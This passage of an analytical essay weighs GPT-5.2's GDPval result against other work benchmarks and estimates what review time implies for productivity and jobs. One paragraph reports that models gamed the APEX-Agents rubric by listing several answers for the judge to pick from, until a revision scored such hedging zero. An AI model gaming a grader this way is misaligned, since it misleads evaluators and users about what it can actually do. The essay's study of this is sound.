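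A project counts as automated if a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. The researchers had tried detailed rubrics, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. They report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time, so the figure doesn't by itself show that these judgments are more reliable than GDPval's, where agreement was 71%.

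GPT-5.2 completed 2.5% of the 240 projects in the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* at medium reasoning effort and 2.1% at the default setting, according to Scale Labs' leaderboard. GPT-5 completed 1.7%. GPT-5.2 scored 32 points higher than GPT-5 on GDPval, but at medium effort it completed only about two more RLI projects.

By July 2026 the best score had risen to 15.8%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, while GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Some of this progress came from a better set-up. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticises the work until it approves it or the budget runs out. The organisation published results with this set-up for only three models, all newer than GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.2's 2.5% may understate what it could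 have scored with the same set-up.

One of GPT-5.5's failures shows why this work is hard to judge. For a bathroom redesign, it delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture supposedly showed was crude and malformed. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did.

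### APEX-Agents

APEX-Agents is closer to GDPval in subject matter. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and experts estimated that they take 1.8 hours on average. Teams of professionals created them by acting out client projects for five to ten days, with emails, chat messages and spreadsheets. This produced 33 simulated offices with an average of 166 files each. In one task, the model has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, using a file system that also contains another client's documents and privacy laws from elsewhere.

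Most tasks end in a short written answer. An AI judge checks the answer against a rubric of one to ten items, and the model passes only if the answer meets every item. GPT-5.2 passed 23.0% of the time, second to Gemini 3 Flash at 24.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-5 passed 18.3% of the time.

Vidgen and colleagues also measured consistency, which GDPval's published scores do not show, by running every task eight times. GPT-5.2 passed 40.0% of the tasks at least once but only 11.0% on all eight tries. An employer who gave it one of these tasks would often not know in advance whether that attempt would succeed.

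Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents, has since revised the test, partly because models had learned to exploit the rubric, which checked only whether the right answer was present. A model could list several answers and leave the judge to find the correct one. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version, in which such hedging scores zero. Experts also cut the test to 80 tasks per field and made sure that each has one correct answer. The clearer tasks raised scores overall, so GPT-5.2's 23.0% is not directly comparable with the new results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 75.5% at the end of September (Mercor, *APEX Benchmarks*), and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 82.4% by late October (Mercor, *APEX newsletter*).

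The revised test also provides newer evidence on missing context, which was a problem for GPT-5 when prompts were shortened. Some of the information a model needs is now in old emails and messages, as it might be in a real firm, and the instructions mention this. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July 2026, searched the messages in only about 15% of its runs, although its results improved considerably when it did. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched them in 93%. Whether a model looks for the information it needs therefore seems to depend partly on habit, which developers can train.

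### Twelve accountants

APEX-Agents has no human score for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether 23% is a poor score. Experts who had not written the tasks completed 96 of them from scratch to check that they were feasible and fair. Vidgen and colleagues report the experts' times but no pass rate. Mercor later ran a small trial in accounting that shows why a human score matters.

For *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) hired 12 licensed accountants who averaged about five and a half years' experience. Each worked through four month-end closes, searching a company's files for the right numbers and producing a table of results. Their average score was about 37%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. GPT-5, which is older than GPT-5.2, also scored well above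 the accountants, at about 69%.

Barton cautions that the task writers originally designed the tasks to defeat AI models, with well-hidden requirements that build on one another, so overlooking one number could ruin the result. They expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no prior knowledge of the company. The trial is small, and its participants were less experienced than GDPval's professionals. But it supports OpenAI's narrower claim that models can beat professionals at well-specified tasks. It also shows that a professional can score far below 100% on a strict rubric.

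The tasks were simplified versions of those in APEX-Accounting, another Mercor benchmark. According to Mercor, the best model scored 61.8% on the full version at the end of September.

### GDPx

The lowest recent scores come from GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading. In the launch article, *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call GDPval "woefully inadequate" for today's best models because OpenAI designed it before AI agents were in wide use. They also think choosing occupations by their share of GDP is a mistake, since they expect AI's first trillion dollars of revenue to come from a few specialised fields.

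The leaderboard in SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* does not include GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 leads it with 12.0%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%. Almost every model scored zero in finance and law. Safety filters lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so total scores partly reflect what developers allow their models to do.

The criticism of GDPval is fair for late 2026, when scores on it had levelled off, but it is a weaker objection to the claim about GPT-5.2. A test that leaves out government, real estate and insurance, and concentrates on problems that the best models usually fail, provides little evidence about ordinary office work.

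### Why the scores differ so much

The table sets the five tests side by side. A dash means that no GPT-5.2 score is available.

| Test | Typical task | What counts as success | GPT-5.2 | Best later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Office document, median 5 hours | An expert finds it as good as or better than a professional's | 70.9% | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance project, median 11.5 hours | A reasonable client would accept it as at least equal to the freelancer's | 2.5% | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
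| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting or legal task, average 1.8 hours | It meets every item on a rubric | 23.0% | 82.4% on version 1.1 (Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026) |
| Accountant trial | Month-end close | Accuracy against a rubric | – | 100% (Claude Opus 5, October 2026) |
| GDPx | Specialist problem chosen to be hard | The model solves it | – | 12.0% (Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026) |

The pass criterion explains little of the largest gap, between 70.9% and 2.5%. Both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index measure the share of cases in which human judges find the AI's work at least as good as a professional's, though the index also requires that a client would accept it. The main difference must be in the work itself. Brand and Burnham suggested that the freelance projects take longer and that models are weaker with images, video and sound than with text. Later data from the Center for AI Safety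 are evidence against the first explanation, because success rates on the index did not fall as projects got longer. The type of work is therefore the better explanation. It also fits the few successes of the 2025 models, which included report writing and data retrieval, both typical of GDPval, along with simple audio and image jobs.

GPT-5.2's failure on the index is therefore compatible with its success on GDPval. But the failure does rule out OpenAI's claim if "knowledge work" is loosely taken to mean anything a person does on a computer.

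Strict grading explains part of GPT-5.2's low score on APEX-Agents. Partial credit would have raised the score from 23.0% to 38.7%, the average share of rubric items it met, which is still far below its GDPval result. The cluttered files and the way Mercor's experts wrote the tasks probably each explain some of the remaining gap. The experts could test drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and make them harder in response, whereas GDPval's writers aimed for representative work. Low scores on tasks that were made harder for AI, or chosen for their difficulty as in GDPx, are useful for ranking models but don't measure the share of ordinary work those models can do.

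Because some tests are stricter than others, steady progress can also look like a series of sudden jumps, as models pass one test while still failing another. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found broad, continuous improvement and little evidence of abrupt jumps in narrow areas. On that view, GPT-5.2 met OpenAI's standard for parity with professionals during a general rise in quality, and how good a model must be to reach parity depends on the test.

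Commercial interests may also affect how difficult these tests are. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* states that the company licenses datasets made by the same network of experts that builds its benchmarks. Scale AI is in a similar business, and SemiAnalysis, which sells research, built GDPx with 14 specialised data companies. Firms that sell expert data benefit when a test shows that models still have much to learn, just as OpenAI benefits when its model does well. The accountant trial is somewhat more credible because Mercor published a result that went against this interest, in which the models had nothing left to learn from the tasks.

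None of these comparisons shows how models handle the work that GDPval leaves out. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents each grade a single answer to a single request, and the accountants' trial involved no clients, so a model that scored 100% on all four might still be bad at noticing that a client has asked for the wrong thing.

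## What the result implies for costs, productivity and jobs

Alongside the 70.9% score, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking produced its GDPval deliverables more than 11 times as fast as the professionals and at less than 1% of the cost. OpenAI concluded only that the model can help with professional work "when paired with human oversight". It said the estimates come from "historical metrics", which it did not explain, and that speed in ChatGPT may vary.

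Both figures cover only the production of the deliverable. They compare the model's running time with a professional's working hours, and the price OpenAI charges developers with the professional's wage. In September 2025, OpenAI's researchers estimated that leading models were roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts. Axios pointed out that such numbers leave out the human input that real work requires.

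The speed advantage has also shrunk. A GDPval task takes a professional 404 minutes on average. GPT-5 was 90 times faster, taking about 4.5 minutes per task. GPT-5.2 scored higher but was at least 11 times faster than a professional, so it took up to 37 minutes, or up to about eight times as long as GPT-5. It still cost under $4 for work that would cost $361 in wages.

### Checking and redoing the work

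Before anyone uses a model's deliverable, somebody has to check it, and somebody has to redo it if it is not good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues included both steps in a "try once, then fix it" calculation. An expert gives the task to the model, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if the result falls short. The expected time is

E[T] = M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the time the model takes, R is the time the expert needs for the review, w is the probability that the model's work is good enough, and H is the time the expert would need without the model. The first two terms apply to every task. The last applies only when the model fails, which happens with probability 1 − w. Dividing H by E[T] gives the speed-up.

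For GPT-5, H is 404 minutes, R is 109, M is about 4.5 and w is 0.39. The expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

and 404 / 360 gives the paper's figure of 1.12. A model that works 90 times faster than a professional thus makes the professional only 1.12 times faster.

Patwardhan and colleagues define w as the rate at which experts rated the model's work better than the professional's. But their w for GPT-5, 39.0%, is close to its win-or-tie rate of 38.8% and well above its clear-win rate of 35.5%, so they seem to have counted ties as successes. Counting ties is reasonable because work rated equal to a professional's is usually good enough to use.

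OpenAI's announcement does not include this calculation for GPT-5.2. The table's rough estimate uses the announced speed and cost ratios and the paper's values for H and R. In the cost calculation, H is $361 and R is $86.

| Model | Success rate (w) | Speed-up, model alone | Speed-up, try once | Cost advantage, try once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.90× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.13× |
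| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.18× |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, ties count (estimate) | 70.9% | 11× | 1.5× | 1.9× |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, clear wins only (estimate) | 49.8% | 11× | 1.2× | 1.3× |

GPT-4o made experts slower, because they spent nearly two hours reviewing work that they usually had to redo. A model saves time only if w is greater than (M + R)/H, which is 28% for GPT-5 and 36% for the slower GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's w is well above 36% even without ties. With ties counted, an expert would save an estimated 2 hours 20 minutes or so on an average task of 6 hours 44 minutes, which is a large saving but far less than an 11-fold speedup.

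The formula also assumes that the expert waits during the 37 minutes the model runs. If the expert does something else in that time, the speed-up in working time rises to about 1.8 with ties and 1.3 without.

### What the estimate assumes

The estimate uses the review time for GPT-5's generation of models. Patwardhan and colleagues measured how long graders took the first time they saw a task, which may be longer than an employee would need for a familiar type of report. But the graders could compare the work with a professional's version, which an employee would not have. If GPT-5.2's work took one hour to review, the speed-up with ties would be 1.9 instead of 1.5.

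Review time matters more as models improve. In *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time AI saves, Lijo (2026) calculates that reviewing every output would limit GPT-5's speed-up to 3.6 times, even if its work always passed review. The limit would be about 2.8 times at GPT-5.2's running time. Larger gains would require employers to review faster or trust the model enough to skip some reviews.

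The formula also counts every failure as a task the expert must redo from scratch, but in practice an expert could often repair the model's draft. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losing work, they rated only about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. If the share were the same for GPT-5.2 and experts redid only that work, the speed-up would be about 2.2.

Using averages causes an error in the other direction. Models of GPT-5's generation failed more often on long tasks, which take the longest to redo. Suppose a model succeeds at a one-hour task and fails at a nine-hour one. Its success rate is 50% and the average task takes five hours, so the formula allows 2.5 hours per task for redoing work. But the expert spends nine hours redoing the failed task, which averages 4.5 hours per task. If GPT-5.2 has the same weakness, the savings in the table are too high.

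Patwardhan and colleagues also considered an expert who keeps asking the model until it succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the expected time is (M + R)/w, which gives a speed-up of 1.39 for GPT-5 and about 2.0 for GPT-5.2 with ties. But a model that has failed a task once is likely to fail it again. On the APEX-Agents office tasks, GPT-5.2 passed 23.0% of the time. If its attempts had been independent at that rate, it would have solved 88% of the tasks at least once in eight tries, but it solved only 40%. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that the formula also leaves out something that would increase the speed-up, because an expert would improve the request after each failure and get quicker at reviewing.

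The most serious omission, which Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge, is the cost of errors that the reviewer misses. They also don't account for the possibility that a professional's own work is bad too, or for the review it would normally get.

Lijo proposes comparing any time saved with the number of additional errors that get through, and calculating how much an error would have to cost to cancel the saving. On the estimate above, GPT-5.2 saves about $166 per task if ties count. If the reviewer missed an error in one additional task in 100, errors costing about $16,600 each would cancel that saving. A mistake in a legal memo could cost that much, but one in a concierge's manual probably wouldn't.

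Such errors are more likely when reviewers trust a model too much. In a small experiment, Lijo had AI reviewers check AI-written briefs based on company filings. When told that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it actually did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. A reviewer who knew the true error rate let none through. People may behave differently, but Lijo also cites consultants who worked faster with AI on a task beyond its abilities and were more often wrong. A worker who has read that a model performs "at or above a human expert level" has a reason to check its work less carefully.

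### From tasks to jobs

Workers in the 44 occupations GDPval covers earn about $3 trillion a year, but multiplying that sum by GPT-5.2's 70.9% score would not give the value of the work it could automate. The benchmark does not measure how much of their time workers spend on tasks like these, and somebody still has to define the task and check the result even when the model wins.

A simple calculation shows how a gain on tasks becomes a smaller gain on a job. If a worker spends a share s of their hours on tasks that a model makes k times faster, the share of all hours saved is

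s × (1 − 1/k).

Financial analysts, consultants and lawyers surveyed for APEX-Agents said they spend 47% of their time on core activities. If all of that work were as well specified as GDPval's tasks, which is a generous assumption, the estimates for GPT-5.2 imply that it would save 16% of working hours counting ties, or 6% without them. That is about 2.5 to 6.5 hours in a 40-hour week.

The effect of a 16% time saving on employment depends on demand. A firm with a fixed amount of work would need 16% fewer hours and might hire fewer people. A firm that attracted 20% more work because it had become cheaper or faster would need about as many hours as before. GDPval does not measure demand, so its results cannot be used to predict which outcome is more likely.

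Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated that people would use the results to make premature claims about job replacement or to single out roles for automation. They wrote that their findings are "not intended to inform or justify personnel decisions", such as hiring, firing or pay. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 announcement, which was aimed at the companies that make such decisions, did not repeat this warning.

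### Early warning or slow adoption?

Some readers treated GDPval as an early sign of job displacement. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's New Benchmark Shows AI Does Knowledge Work 100X Faster and Cheaper* called the first results "a wake-up call for every knowledge worker and business leader". The 100X figure in that headline leaves out the time and cost of human review, so it is a poor guide for business leaders.

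A post on the forum LessWrong, *GDPval models could automate the U.S. economy by 2027*, fitted a trend to the scores of three models and projected that experts would prefer AI work 75% of the time by mid-2026 and 95% by late 2027. It concluded that AI could automate most of current US GDP as early as 2027. The post describes the projection as highly uncertain because it rests on three data points, and says that new kinds of valuable work may appear.

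The projected score for 2026 was, if anything, too low, since GPT-5.4 reached 83.0% in March, counting ties. But progress then slowed, and the score doesn't support a conclusion about GDP anyway, because the wages of the 44 occupations amount to only about a tenth of US GDP and the test leaves out much of the work those occupations do.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) takes the opposite position. It praises the care that went into GDPval but cites the benchmark as an example of why using benchmarks to predict job automation is "fundamentally flawed". That goes a little too far, because a model that could not do GDPval's tasks would be unlikely to replace the people who do them. A high score is better understood as a necessary condition for automating this kind of work than as a forecast of when it will happen.

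OpenAI itself expected adoption to lag behind the models' abilities. In *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), published in the same month as GPT-5.2, it wrote that the main constraints on organisations were no longer the models or tools but "organizational readiness and implementation". This view is convenient for a seller because it attributes disappointing results to the customer, but it also fits the slow spread of electricity and computers.

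### Do better scores lead to more use?

A year after the GPT-5.2 announcement, OpenAI tested whether GDPval predicts what businesses do. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, examines how customers on the company's two business plans used its most capable reasoning models. Between 20 April and 22 November, weekly requests per active user to these models rose 3.5-fold, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Requests to all models rose only 1.4-fold, so much of the growth came from people switching to stronger models.

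Mokski and Sarkar then compared 19 types of department, such as engineering, sales and administration. The share of requests going to frontier models tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval. The correlation was 0.34, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They concluded that benchmarks may help forecast usage but do not account for everything that influences it.

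Even that cautious conclusion slightly overstates the evidence. A correlation of 0.34 means that differences in GDPval gains account for about 12% of the variation in usage growth. With only 19 departments, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the data are compatible with either no relationship or a strong one. GDPval has few tasks per occupation, so each department's measured gain is noisy, and such noise usually weakens a correlation.

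The study also measures requests, not finished work or profit. Technical departments might have adopted new models faster because they enjoy trying them, regardless of the benchmark results. The sample includes only users who were already OpenAI customers, so it provides no evidence about firms that decided not to buy.

Other OpenAI data show that AI use is growing quickly but unevenly. According to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), the 10% of firms that use AI most generate 8.3 times as much model output per active user as typical firms. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating longer tasks to AI agents, in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026). The number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. More than 10% of users managed at least three agents at once at some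 point each week, which supports the idea that workers don't have to wait for a model to finish.

Johnston and colleagues also found that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role produced 13 times as much model output in June 2026 as in the previous November. The amount of legal work that person did is very unlikely to have grown as much. Volume of text is a poor measure of productivity, and every page that somebody has to check adds to the review time in the formula.

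### Productivity and employment so far

In the GPT-5.2 announcement, OpenAI reported that the average user of ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large organisations, said AI saved them 40 to 60 minutes a day. Over a five-day week, that is between three and five hours, which is within the range calculated above for GPT-5.2. But the users were describing earlier models and all kinds of work, so the match does not test the formula. They also worked for employers that had chosen to pay for the product.

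Across the whole workforce, time savings are much more concentrated. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 US adults from the summer of 2026. Most workers (55%) did not use AI for work even once a month. A third said it saved them at least an hour a week. The 9% who said it saved them eight hours or more accounted for over half of the hours saved, and savings rose steeply with education, income and seniority.

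These are workers' own estimates, which nobody checked by timing the work. Time savings are hard to measure even under controlled conditions. METR ran a randomised trial in which software developers worked on 246 tasks with and without AI tools, and found that the tools slowed them down. Lijo reanalysed the data and got a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the definition of the average effect. The same data were consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The trial is weak evidence about GPT-5.2 because it tested older tools.

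National statistics do not yet show a large effect from AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a working paper by Federal Reserve staff, reviewed the evidence available up to about June 2026 and found that the effects on the labour market "appear small and somewhat mixed". US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but the paper attributes the rise mainly to other causes because most of it came before generative AI spread. Adoption was growing quickly, but most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

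Early-career workers and a few narrow occupations showed some signs of change. This pattern would make sense if AI is best at well-specified tasks, because senior staff often define the work they hand to junior colleagues. But the evidence does not show that the ability GDPval measures caused the change, and GDPval compares models with experienced professionals, not beginners.

Despite the small effects so far, Carollo and colleagues think most of the transition is still to come. They expect that AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, because it is spreading widely, prompting related inventions and still improving. They give no date, which makes the prediction difficult to test. Six months of small effects after GPT-5.2 are consistent with their view, but also with the view that the benchmark has little to do with the economy.
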